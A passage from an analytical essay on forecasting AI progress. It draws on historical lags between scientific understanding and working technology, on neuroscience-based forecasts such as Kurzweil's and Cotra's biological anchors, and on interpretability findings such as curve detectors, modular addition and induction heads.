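Cheap, fast tests may explain that exception. The Wrights could try dozens of wing shapes in a few months, and CRISPR researchers could check an edit in a dish of cells. Testing a new idea about confinement at full scale can require a new tokamak, which takes a decade to build and needs a government's approval. Protein prediction fits this explanation less well. Anyone with a computer could test a method on known structures, but progress nearly stopped for over a decade, apparently because the programs needed both more sequences and a better network design.

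The cases best support the view that lags end quickly when somebody is seriously trying and can keep going after many failures. That conclusion is tentative, because four causes, each present or absent, make 16 combinations, and there are only 14 cases. It is also easy, after learning how the story ended, to judge that a test was "cheap" or an effort "serious". The conclusion would be convincing only if someone scored the cases without knowing the lags.

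### Years or effort

Measuring a lag in years treats a year of neglect the same as a year of work. This is plainly wrong for the laser, since hardly anyone worked on it for most of its 43-year lag. If the lag depends on effort, a sudden increase in researchers should shorten it, and a forecast should account for the size of the field as well as the time elapsed.

Davidson's model allows for this by redefining a trial. In one version, a trial is a 1 per cent increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on the problem. This assumes that each added researcher-year matters less as the total grows, so ten researcher-years matter far more in a field that has had a hundred than in one that has had a million.

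Davidson assumed that a field's total typically grows by 4.3 per cent a year in American research, which gives about four such trials a year. He estimated 11 per cent for AI, which gives about ten. That raised his central estimate for AGI by 2036 from 4 to 8 per cent. When he instead defined a trial as a 1 per cent increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system, the estimate rose to 15 per cent, partly because he also gave weight to a later start date for that version.

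The same assumption gives a rough idea of what AI labour could do. At 4.3 per cent a year, a field's total effort doubles in about 16 years. If AI systems did as much research in one year as people had done in the field's whole history, that year would contain 16 years' worth of trials. A second doubling would take twice as much work as the first, so AI labour would have to double every year to keep up that pace.

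This way of counting has limits in fusion, where more researchers could not have substituted for building the next machine. Broader statistics also give little support for a simple link between effort and speed, since the delay between a scientific finding and its use in a clean-energy patent has grown since the 1980s. Effort seems to shorten a lag only when it goes into the step holding up the work.

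### Which steps AI could shorten

Mathematics offers the clearest evidence, because a proof needs no factory. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* applied the Kaplan–Meier estimator to conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, using a list from 2014 that it updated in 2020. The conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, and the curve was close to exponential, which means that a conjecture's chance of falling in any given year did not depend on how long it had been open. That chance was

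1 − 0.5^(1/100) ≈ 0.7 per cent

AI Impacts warns that various biases probably distort the result. AI has also changed the rate, so one based on conjectures that people solved up to 2020 is no longer a sensible guide to the next decade. In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometric graph theory open since 1946, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. That result alone would prove little, since at 0.7 per cent a year about two in five conjectures are resolved within 80 years anyway. But AI had already helped to solve other problems associated with Paul Erdős. AI models also solved more than half of the research problems in a test called First Proof, with varying amounts of human help, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

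AI can also lead people to put in more effort. Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service support, took six months off in 2024 to concentrate on mathematics, partly because language models were becoming so capable. He became one of the most active commenters on a website for open problems (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

Among the cases in the table, AI labour would probably have helped most with the laser, the maser and radio, which mainly lacked people willing to work on them. An AI system could work through thousands of neglected predictions and pick out those a laboratory could test with off-the-shelf parts. Much of the design work for wings, magnets and enzymes also consists of calculation, and machine-learning systems already do a large part of protein design.

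Other steps take time however clever the designer is. A commercial electrolysis cell should last at least 40,000 hours, and testing one for that long takes more than four and a half years. Engineers can age materials faster with heat or higher currents, but they then have to show that this causes the same kind of damage as normal use. Drug developers have to test medicines in patients, and some harms appear only after years.

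The drug data allow a rough calculation. The typical drug in the largest of those samples took 28 years to reach its first clinical trial and about eight more to win approval. If AI made everything before the trials ten times as fast and left the trials alone, the total would be

28 ÷ 10 + 8 ≈ 11 years

Making the early research a hundred times as fast would save only another two and a half years. Even the tenfold figure is generous, because much of the early research consists of experiments on cells and animals, which grow at their own pace. But the eight years can be shortened. COVID-19 vaccines got through trials in months, when companies and regulators overlapped steps they usually do in sequence.

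Construction is harder to judge. ITER's builders don't expect to use deuterium–tritium fuel until 2039, and better plasma theory won't speed up physical work such as setting concrete. It could let them build a smaller machine, as stronger magnets have done for SPARC, or avoid building one that would fall short of expectations. Epoch AI thinks automated AI research could plausibly make AI systems improve very quickly, but questions whether a shortage of skilled workers is the main constraint on other technologies.

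Epoch AI also cites contrary work by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks. Construction time would then depend on the number of robots. However, his system reproduces technology that engineers already know how to build, while the first power plant of a new kind usually has faults that nobody finds until it runs.

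## Forecasts that argue from neuroscience

The brain can't go into the table of lags because scientists don't yet understand the principle it works by, so there is no date to measure the lag from. Neuroscientists know a great deal about single neurons and some circuits, but not how the whole brain produces intelligence. Forecasters disagree about how soon neuroscience will explain this and whether AI depends on that explanation.

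### Kurzweil's dates

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known optimistic forecast. Kurzweil (2005), in *So what is the singularity?*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Matching the brain takes about 10¹⁶ calculations a second. Supercomputers will manage that around 2010, and $1,000 of hardware will by 2020.
2. The resolution of brain scanning doubles about every year, and researchers already have models of a couple of dozen brain regions.
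3. They will therefore have effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s.
4. Those models will give AI developers the methods they lack, so machines will match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s.

Supercomputers passed 10¹⁶ operations a second in 2011, almost on time. Cheap hardware was further behind. A graphics card costing under $1,000 in 2020 performed about 3 × 10¹³ operations a second at ordinary precision. The forecast about brain models failed. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed twenty years of work on recording, mapping and simulating brains, and found that nobody had yet recorded the full brain of any organism, even a worm, at the resolution of single neurons.

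Kurzweil seems to have assumed too high a growth rate. Researchers can now record about 100 times as many neurons at once in small animals as they could 25 years ago, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, which is a doubling every 3.8 years. Kurzweil's rate of doubling every year would have produced a 33-million-fold increase. He was writing about scan resolution, not the number of neurons recorded, so the comparison is loose, but the difference is enormous.

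Kurzweil's date for human-level AI looks much better than his date for brain models. This is a problem for the argument, because the AI was supposed to come from the models. He could reply that he relied mainly on the growth of computing power and expected brain research only to "expand the toolkit" of AI developers. That is a fair reading of what he wrote, but it means the neuroscience adds little to the forecast.

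### Markram's simulated brain

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, wanted to learn how the brain works by building a copy of it in a computer. His Blue Brain Project began in 2005 with small pieces of rat brain. In 2009 he told a TED conference that a functional artificial human brain would be possible within ten years, according to *Scientist predicts functional artificial brain in 10 years* (New Atlas, 2009).

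The model he described had 10,000 neurons, each needing about as much computing power as a laptop could supply. A human brain has 86 billion:

86,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 8.6 million

To grow that much in ten years, the simulation would have had to double in size about every five months. It would also have needed data on the other 86 billion neurons.

The European Union backed a version of the plan in 2013. Markram said the new Human Brain Project would reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* (2023) reports that the project involved around 500 scientists and did not achieve this. It did produce detailed maps of about 200 brain regions, a model of part of the hippocampus with 5 million neurons, and personalised brain models that French surgeons have tested on patients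 with epilepsy. The European Commission's *Human Brain Project 10 years assessment* (2024) is favourable and credits the project with a new way of doing digital neuroscience. Yves Frégnac, a member of the project, was less impressed and said he saw only "bits of the brain".

Full funding would not have bought the data Markram's project needed, although his defenders can blame money and management, as fusion researchers do. The project received €607 million of a promised €1 billion. More than 150 scientists signed a protest letter in 2014, and the project's board removed its leadership the next year. But even the full €1 billion would have covered only a small fraction of the cost of mapping the connections of a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, that taking the images would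 cost $200–300 million and paying people to correct the computer's tracing of them would cost another $7–21 billion.

### Forty years with a map of the worm

Small animals offer a better test of mechanism copying. In 1986 John White and colleagues in Cambridge published the first *connectome*, a map of an animal's neurons and the connections between them (MindStudio, *What Is Brain Emulation?*). They mapped *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons.

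Forty years after White's map, no simulated worm does everything a real one does. Models based on the connectome, some with simulated bodies, can reproduce specific behaviours, according to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) proposes the worm for a "first actual attempt" at building up a whole nervous system from its molecules. Full worm simulation is a censored case at 40 years if we count from White's map, but 1986 is not really a principle date because the map did not explain how the nervous system works.

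A standard simplified model of a neural circuit shows what is missing from the map. For each neuron i,

τᵢ × dvᵢ/dt = −vᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ f(vⱼ) + Iᵢ

Here vᵢ is the activity of neuron i, τᵢ sets how quickly that activity fades, and Iᵢ is the input from the senses. The function f turns the activity of another neuron, j, into a signal, and wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection that carries the signal to neuron i. This strength is positive if the connection excites neuron i and negative if it inhibits it.

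A connectome shows which of the wᵢⱼ are nonzero. The number and size of the contacts between two neurons roughly indicate how strong their connection is, but the map doesn't directly give the exact strength, the value of τ or the shape of f. The worm has several thousand connections, so a modeller must estimate thousands of numbers, and many different sets of values can produce the same wriggle.

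The equation has no rule for changing the strengths, so the simulated animal can't learn. It also leaves out *neuromodulators*, chemicals that spread widely through the brain and change how whole circuits behave over seconds to minutes. "You would have no idea where to put that in a neural network", the neurobiologist Mac Shine says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025). Individual neurons can also do more than the equation allows. A maggot has a neuron with 130 inputs and 200 outputs that only signals how far the body has stretched.

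The fruit fly is a more encouraging case. In 2024 a large collaboration published the connectome of an adult fly's brain, a map of the connections between its roughly 139,000 neurons. Philip Shiu, one of Zanichelli's co-authors, and his colleagues used it to build a model of the whole brain. They gave every neuron the same simple electrical behaviour, took the connections from the map, and relied on predictions of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts, as it does in a real fly. So a map and some crude guesses can be enough to reproduce a reflex, but they are unlikely to be enough for memory, which depends on changes that the model leaves out.

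This copy also appeared within months of the map, while the worm's modellers have been working for decades. The fly's modellers had better computers and could check their results against decades of experiments on particular fly neurons. They also attempted something easier than modelling a complete fly.

The summary sheet *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names experimental data as the main barrier to simulating larger brains. Computing power used to be the main obstacle, but engineers have now run simulations close to the size of a human brain on large clusters of graphics chips, using very simplified neurons. The sheet puts the cost of mapping one neuron at about $16,000 in 1986 and projects about $1 by 2030, a halving roughly every three years. At $1 per neuron, a human connectome would cost around $86 billion. The Wellcome estimate for the mouse works out at $100 to $300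 per neuron, so the cost would have to fall very steeply in the next few years to match the projection.

Zanichelli and colleagues think faithful models of brains with fewer than a million neurons could be possible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. They also estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world were working directly on brain emulation in 2025. If progress has been slow partly because the field is small, as it was for the laser, then the forty years spent on the worm may make the problem look harder than it is.

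### Allen's complexity brake

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft who also founded the Allen Institute, published the best-known pessimistic argument in 2011. He and his colleague Mark Greaves were replying to Kurzweil, who had predicted that AI would transform civilisation by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) sets the argument out in steps, which come down to these:

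1. Human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast hardware.
2. That software can come only from a detailed understanding of the brain, from duplicating a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch.
3. Scientists won't understand the brain in detail by 2045. Discoveries come irregularly, and each level of the brain they explain reveals a more complicated one below it. Allen called this the *complexity brake*.
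4. Nobody will duplicate a brain by then either, because a scan is useless without knowing how the parts behave.
5. AI researchers are far from building an equivalent from scratch, and their progress is not speeding up.
6. So there will be no human-level AI by 2045.

Allen's claims about neuroscience have held up well. He and Greaves pointed out that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, a comparison that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* also discusses. The history of the worm's connectome since 1986 supports their point.

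His claim about AI research fared much worse. In 2012, a year after the article appeared, a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15 per cent, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. Investment and progress in AI accelerated from then on. The argument works only if all three routes are closed, so it fails if developers can build AI from scratch, however little anyone understands the brain.

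2045 is still 19 years away, and AI may yet run into a complexity brake of its own, but that would be a new argument and would need evidence from AI. AI Impacts made a related criticism in 2015, saying that Allen's claims were too qualitative to test. Even if progress is slow and much remains to be done, the work could take twenty years or two hundred.

### What AI has taken from neuroscience

The history of neural networks provides some measured lags between brain science and AI, but for single ideas rather than for intelligence as a whole.

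| Finding about the brain | AI method | L |
|---|---|---|
| 1943: McCulloch and Pitts describe neurons as on–off logic devices | 1958: perceptron | 15 years |
| 1949: Hebb proposes that connections strengthen with use | 1958: perceptron | 9 years |
| 1962: Hubel and Wiesel describe layers in the visual cortex | 1980: neocognitron | 18 years |
| 1962: the same | 2012: AlexNet | 50 years |
| 1997: dopamine signals match a learning rule | 1988: temporal-difference learning | −9 years |

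Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron was a machine that learned by adjusting the strengths of its connections. The psychologist Donald Hebb had hypothesized that the brain learns in a similar way, but experimenters did not report a lasting strengthening of connections between neurons until 1973. The perceptron came 9 years after Hebb's proposal but 15 years before that evidence, so measuring from the evidence changes the lag from 9 years to −15.

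Between 1959 and 1962, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some neurons responded to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place. Others responded to the same edge over a wider area, as if they were combining signals from several neurons of the first kind. In 1980 the engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built this arrangement into the neocognitron, a program that recognised handwritten characters. Layers that detected features alternated with layers that tolerated small shifts in the features' positions.

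AlexNet had the same basic plan 32 years later. Its additions came mostly from outside neuroscience. Its designers trained it by *backpropagation*, a method that works backwards from an error to calculate how much each connection contributed. Geoffrey Hinton and others had made the method widely known in 1986, and according to Quanta Magazine it was not directly based on neuroscience. The designers also had more than a million labelled photographs and fast graphics chips. So Hubel and Wiesel's finding gave engineers a useful design within 18 years, but the design performed well only after others had supplied the training method, the data and the hardware.

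With temporal-difference learning, the engineering came first. The computer scientist Richard Sutton published the method in 1988 as a way for a program to learn predictions from experience. At each step the program calculates an error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward the program has just received, V is its estimate of the rewards still to come, and γ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The program raises V(now) if δ is positive, which means things are going better than expected, and lowers V(now) if δ is negative.

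Suppose a monkey hears a tone and then gets a drop of juice worth 1. At first it doesn't expect the juice, so when the juice arrives, δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After training, the tone makes it expect the juice, so δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice then fails to come, δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Wolfram Schultz had recorded this pattern in neurons that release dopamine, a neuromodulator. They fired in response to unexpected juice, stopped responding to juice the monkey expected, and fired less than usual when expected juice didn't arrive. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that this pattern matched Sutton's rule. By then a program using the rule had already played backgammon at close to the level of the best human players.

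Sutton's work grew out of psychologists' theories of how animals learn. Like Newcomen, he had the part of the science he needed. In this case, neuroscientists understood their own data better because engineers had already worked out the mathematics.

Neuroscientists have found, The Transmitter reports, that networks trained only to recognise images responded to pictures much as neurons in a monkey's brain do, although nobody had designed them to. Engineers can therefore arrive at something like a natural mechanism without copying it, which makes it harder to distinguish a copy from a substitute.

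More recent AI methods draw less on the brain. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* lists several ideas taken from the brain, including *dropout*, in which a network randomly ignores some of its units during training, much as connections between real neurons sometimes fail to pass on a signal. But the transformer, the design behind most language models since 2017, labels each word with its position in the text and compares the words with one another. It has no internal clock and no loops that carry activity from one moment to the next, and its central operation multiplies one set of activities by another, which would be awkward for neurons to do. A forecaster who was waiting in 2016 for the next useful discovery about the brain would not have anticipated the transformer.

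### Kokotajlo and Byrnes on doing without an explanation

Kokotajlo argues that the complexity of the brain tells us almost nothing about how hard AI is to build. In outline:

1. Evolution favours complicated, efficient designs even where simple ones would do.
2. The brain would therefore look complicated and mysterious whether human-level AI was easy or hard to build.
3. So its complexity and mystery are hardly any evidence that such AI is far away.

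He gives several reasons for thinking that evolution would avoid the simple design. A brain ten times as large would need ten times the energy and would not fit through the birth canal. An animal that needed ten times as much experience would spend longer in a dangerous childhood, so evolution builds in instincts instead. Some of the brain's complexity may also keep an animal interested in surviving and reproducing, without adding to its intelligence.

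Probability theory makes the point precisely. Suppose someone gives near-term AI a 25 per cent chance, which is odds of 1 to 3. Suppose they would expect a mysterious brain with 95 per cent probability if AI were near and 99 per cent if it were far. Observing that the brain is mysterious changes the odds to

(1/3) × (0.95/0.99) ≈ 0.32

which is a probability of 24 per cent. The observation is real evidence for the sceptic, but it is worth one percentage point.

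The numbers in this example are invented, and a sceptic could choose others. Kokotajlo explains that to make a better argument, a sceptic would have to name a property of the brain and argue that AI needs it and that developers won't find a way to supply it soon after their networks are large enough. His example is data efficiency, since people learn from far fewer examples than neural networks do. A sceptic could say that running a company or an army offers too few examples for a slow learner, and that decades of research have not closed the gap. Kokotajlo thought this was a good argument but did not accept it. He suspected that somebody in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that aeroplanes would need a bird's energy efficiency.

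Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, expects neuroscience to matter more. He argues that understanding the brain well enough to build AI is much easier than understanding it fully. A worm's nervous system contains many molecular details that might each slightly improve the worm's chances of survival, and it is hard to tell which ones matter. AI developers only need to understand the methods that let people learn language or write programs, and can ignore the chemistry that implements them.

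One of his examples is a ring of 30 neurons that passes a wave of activity round and round. A faithful simulation has to track every cell and connection, while a programmer who knows what the ring is for can write y = sin(ωt + φ). The cochlear implant, which the economist Robin Hanson has used to make a similar point, lets deaf people follow speech without reproducing most of the inner ear.

The difficulty is knowing which details to ignore. For the ear, engineers could measure the sound going in and the nerve signals coming out. Nobody has comparable measurements for whatever produces scientific insight, so separating the brain's method from its chemistry may require much of the understanding that Byrnes hopes to do without.

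In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), Byrnes estimates how soon AI capable of transforming society could follow a scientific breakthrough. He assumes, without fully endorsing the idea, that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm quite unlike today's neural networks, and that people will eventually work it out. He uses the seven years from AlexNet in 2012 to the language model GPT-2 in 2019 to estimate how long engineers need to turn a new method into an industrial one. Because much of the equipment and expertise would carry over, he shortens this to three to six years, then adds up to five for training. He concludes that the chance of such AI arriving less than ten years after the breakthrough is more than about 25 per cent.

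The historical cases support this estimate. A working algorithm would be a design theory. Eight processes in the table of lags have a design-theory date, and all except fusion had a working device within about five years of that date. But historians identify design theories after seeing what worked, and neuroscientists might not recognise the crucial algorithm when they found it. The estimate also doesn't cover when they will find it, which is what a forecast from neuroscience most needs.

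### Cotra's biological anchors

In her 2020 report, usually known as *Bio Anchors*, Open Philanthropy researcher Ajeya Cotra used the brain only to estimate how much computation AI would need, and avoided the question of understanding. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, she began with the computation a brain performs and estimated how much would be needed to train a neural network of similar power. She then worked out when somebody could afford that much computation, allowing for cheaper chips, bigger budgets and more efficient training methods.

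The training requirement was the hard part, so Cotra used several "anchors" and weighted them by how plausible she found them. The lowest was the computation a brain performs while growing up. With Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain and 30 years of about 10⁹ seconds,

10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

She multiplied this by about 1,000 to allow for computers being less efficient than brains, and gave the anchor only 5 per cent of the weight. The highest anchor was all the computation nervous systems performed during evolution. She gave most of the weight to estimates in between, based on how much data large neural networks seemed to need. This produced a median date in the early 2050s.

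Scott Alexander wrote in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that this date looked about twenty years too late. He thinks most of the framework held up. Cotra had expected progress to follow computing power when many people doubted it, and she roughly foresaw the boom in data centres. Her largest error was about *algorithmic progress*, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result.

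| | Cotra's assumption | Measured by Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain from better algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Yearly gain in effective computation | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |
| Years to gain a factor of 10¹² | 22 | 12 |

*Effective computation* is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently developers use it. Alexander thinks the forecast required it to grow by a factor of roughly 10¹², so the last row divides 12 by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly gain, assuming steady growth. Cotra's date was later than the table implies because growth slows down in her model.

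Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress came mainly from one study, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for advanced AI because she thought researchers could improve more easily on a narrow test with a clear score. Later research suggested that frontier methods were in fact improving much faster, and that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

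When the forecaster John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into an updated version of Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030. This is weaker support than it seems, because he used data from after the forecast and there is still no agreed arrival date to compare the result with. The record does show that a single input can make a forecast built on computing power wrong by decades, as happened with fusion forecasts that depended on a budget.

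Cotra's allowance for inefficient computers, which drew on Christiano's comparisons, also has weaknesses. *Open Thread 422* (2026) reports an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that dialysis machines and solar cells have little to do with the state of AI in 2020, since they would have suggested much the same gap twenty years earlier or later. Byrnes adds that Carlsmith had already converted the brain's activity into computer operations, so a further penalty for using computers counts the same inefficiency twice.

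The lifetime anchor has turned out to be more interesting than its 5 per cent weight suggested. In 2022 Google trained PaLM, a language model with 540 billion adjustable numbers, on 780 billion fragments of text. Training takes about six operations per number per fragment:

6 × (5.4 × 10¹¹) × (7.8 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴

If Carlsmith's middle estimate is right, AI developers passed a human lifetime's worth of computation in 2022 with PaLM, which was nowhere near human level. But Kokotajlo's optimist expected success within a few years of that milestone, and progress over the next four years was at least in the direction he predicted. This is an imperfect test of his forecast, because the milestone also called for a network as large as a brain. PaLM had fewer than one adjustable number for every hundred connections in a brain, and its training used as much computation as it did because it was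 trained on thousands of times more words than a person reads in a lifetime.

### AI in late 2026

By late 2026, AI agents often completed programming jobs that take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Neuroscientists were still trying to explain the worm's nervous system. The claim that AI requires an explanation of the brain first is therefore false for at least these abilities.

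Sceptics can say that such abilities fall short of what they meant by intelligence. In 2025 the science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine that AI algorithms "do not understand anything" and that a maggot knows things about the world in a way no computer does. The neuroscientist Srikanth Ramaswamy said that neural networks have no way to reason as a brain does. The mathematical results show that they can reason, if reasoning means producing a correct new proof, though he may still be right that they do not follow the same steps as a brain.

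It is harder to say whether AI will need neuroscience to improve at what it still does badly. Ganguli (2026), in *Daedalus*, argues that biological intelligence still has advantages of many orders of magnitude and that neuroscience will provide clues to closing the gap. Data efficiency is the clearest candidate for such help. Ramaswamy's group has found in preliminary work that networks learn better when their artificial neurons fire at different rates, and has proposed that something like neuromodulators would help networks keep learning after training. Neither the finding nor the proposal shows that AI can't make the same gains another way. Larger networks already learn more from each example than smaller ones, and developers can often produce more examples instead of making networks learn from fewer.

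Brain emulation may now depend more on AI than the reverse. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* examines when emulation could arrive relative to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and whether it would still make a difference. Kurzweil had expected models of the brain to come first. In the Wellcome estimate, wages for people who correct a computer's mistakes make up more than 95 per cent of the cost of a mouse connectome. Better AI could take over that work.

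## Forecasts that argue from interpretability

Developers built working neural networks before anyone could explain how they work. In this respect AI is more like the steam engine, which pumped mines for 112 years before Carnot's theory, than like fusion, where the theory came first. Researchers in *interpretability* are trying to work out how a trained network computes its outputs.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that our lack of understanding of how AI works is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Steam engines and vaccines are both precedents, since people used them before anyone could explain why they worked. But he is right that AI is unusual in one way. He quotes his colleague Chris Olah's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Newcomen chose every valve in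 his engine and knew what it was for, whereas AI developers choose a network's general layout and its training data, and training then sets billions of numbers that no person chose.

People draw three different forecasts from this situation:

- *Reliability*: once researchers understand networks, developers will soon be able to make them reliable.
- *Acceleration*: understanding networks will help developers build stronger ones sooner.
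- *Braking*: AI will stall until researchers understand it.

The reliability and acceleration forecasts depend on how quickly engineers can use an explanation once they have it, while the braking forecast depends on whether they need one. Somebody could accept any one of these forecasts and reject the other two.

### Curve detectors written by hand

InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, contains neurons that respond to curves. Nick Cammarata, Olah and others studied them in *Curve Detectors* in 2020. They chose curves partly because artificial curves are easy to generate, which makes claims about the neurons easy to test.

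In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues explained how the network assembles these neurons from simpler ones that detect lines and edges. To check the explanation, they built an untrained copy by writing a small program that set the connection strengths for hundreds of neurons in five layers, using only the ideas they had extracted. The hand-written neurons responded to artificial curves of many sizes and angles much as the originals did, but coped less well with colour and texture.

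Olah was already showing a hand-written version in a talk in 2020, so the copy followed the explanation within months. The explanation came six years after the network. The copy was useful as evidence that the explanation was correct. Nobody needed it to recognise images, because training had already produced better curve detectors with no extra effort.

### How a small network adds

*Modular addition* is clock arithmetic, in which five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In 2022 researchers reported that small networks trained on such sums first memorise the examples and, much later, suddenly start getting new sums right. They called this *grokking*. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues worked out what one such network had learned. The network added two numbers from 0 to 112 and gave the remainder after division by 113.

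*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the network represents numbers as rotations. In addition modulo 113, for example, the right answer to 100 + 30 is 130 − 113 = 17.

1. The network turns each number into an angle. If 113 steps make a full circle, each step is 3.186°, so 100 becomes 318.6° and 30 becomes 95.6°. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle.
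2. It adds the angles by multiplying and combining those values, using the rule cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and a similar one for sines. The total is 414.2°, which points the same way as 54.2°. The full turn disappears without any extra step, and that takes care of the remainder.
3. It scores every possible answer c by the cosine of the difference between 54.2° and the angle for c. The score is highest, at 1, for c = 17, because 17 × 3.186° = 54.2°.
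4. It repeats the calculation with larger steps. With steps of 3.186°, the wrong answer 18 scores 0.998, which is too close to 1 to be safe. With steps thirty times as large, 18 scores −0.10 and 17 still scores 1. Adding the scores separates the two clearly.

Networks of this kind used between three and eight step sizes, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). Nanda and colleagues tested their account by removing parts of the network and checking that its performance changed as predicted.

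This is one of the most complete explanations anyone has given of a trained network, but it has no direct engineering use, since a programmer can write the same sum in one line. Later researchers found that different training settings could produce a different mechanism for the same task, so the explanation doesn't establish how networks in general add.

Explaining multiplication took three more years. Networks learned modular multiplication just as well, but their internal activity seemed to involve every possible frequency, and researchers concluded that the method was different and harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that researchers had been using the wrong mathematical tool. The network turns multiplication into addition, much as a slide rule does. For instance, the successive powers of 3 leave remainders of 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1 when divided by 7. The numbers 2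 and 4 are second and fourth in that list, and adding those positions gives the sixth entry, 1, which is the remainder when 2 times 4 is divided by 7. With the right tool, the activity looked simple, and the network turned out to be using the rotation method after all.

### A design that came from an explanation

The best example of interpretability helping engineers concerns recall. Transformer language models use *attention* to compare each word with the earlier ones, which takes computation that grows with the square of the text's length. Designers have long wanted a method that needs less computation. *State space models* instead carry forward a running summary of the text, but in 2022 they were worse at language than transformers.

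In 2021 Anthropic's researchers found simple mechanisms in transformers for copying and for continuing patterns. One of them, the *induction head*, looks for an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts whatever came after it. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao et al., 2022) turned this finding into a test for small models. The model reads a string of symbols in which a special marker appears once and then again at the end, and it must predict the symbol that followed the marker the first time. In a harder version, the model reads several pairs of symbols and must recall the partner of one of them.

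| Two-layer model | Induction test (% correct) | Recall of pairs (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The table shows what the older state space models lacked. Fu and colleagues designed the H3 layer to supply it by letting the model remember a recent symbol and compare it with earlier ones. H3 did nearly as well as a transformer on ordinary text. The design came about a year after the explanation.

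A year later, *Zoology* (2023) found that models of this general type still lagged behind transformers on real text, and traced most of the gap to recall, the ability the tests were supposed to measure. The tests required one lookup at the end of each string, while real text requires many at unpredictable places. Fu and colleagues understood enough to improve the design, but they could not tell whether it was finished.

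| Mechanism | In networks by | Explained | Rebuilt or used in a design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve detection | 2014 | 2020 | 2020, by hand |
| Copying from earlier text | 2017 | 2021 | 2022, in H3 |
| Modular addition | 2022 | 2023 | no need |
| Modular multiplication | 2024 or earlier | 2026 | 2024, by formula |

Explanations came one to six years after the networks, and when anyone wanted to use an explanation, doing so took about a year or less. These lags are as short as those for CRISPR and gecko tape, probably because in each case the mechanism is small enough for its explanation to serve as instructions. Multiplication is the strangest entry, because in 2024 researchers wrote down connection strengths that multiply correctly before anyone had explained how trained networks do it.

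### What researchers can explain in a large model

A large language model has millions of neurons, and for years most of them seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore trained a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to separate the concepts.

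Anthropic used this method to find more than 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more, so the 30 million could be 3 per cent or less of the total. Anthropic also traced some chains of concepts. For example, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates "Texas" before answering "Austin".

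Counting concepts doesn't show how much of the model's behaviour they account for. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, proposed a harsher measure, which is to replace the activity in one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, see how much worse the model predicts text, and estimate how little computing power would have been enough to train a model that bad. His estimate was less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the original amount. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that the conversion into computing power is hard to do well. Even so, the estimate shows how a tool can find millions of recognisable concepts and still miss much of what makes a model good at predicting text.

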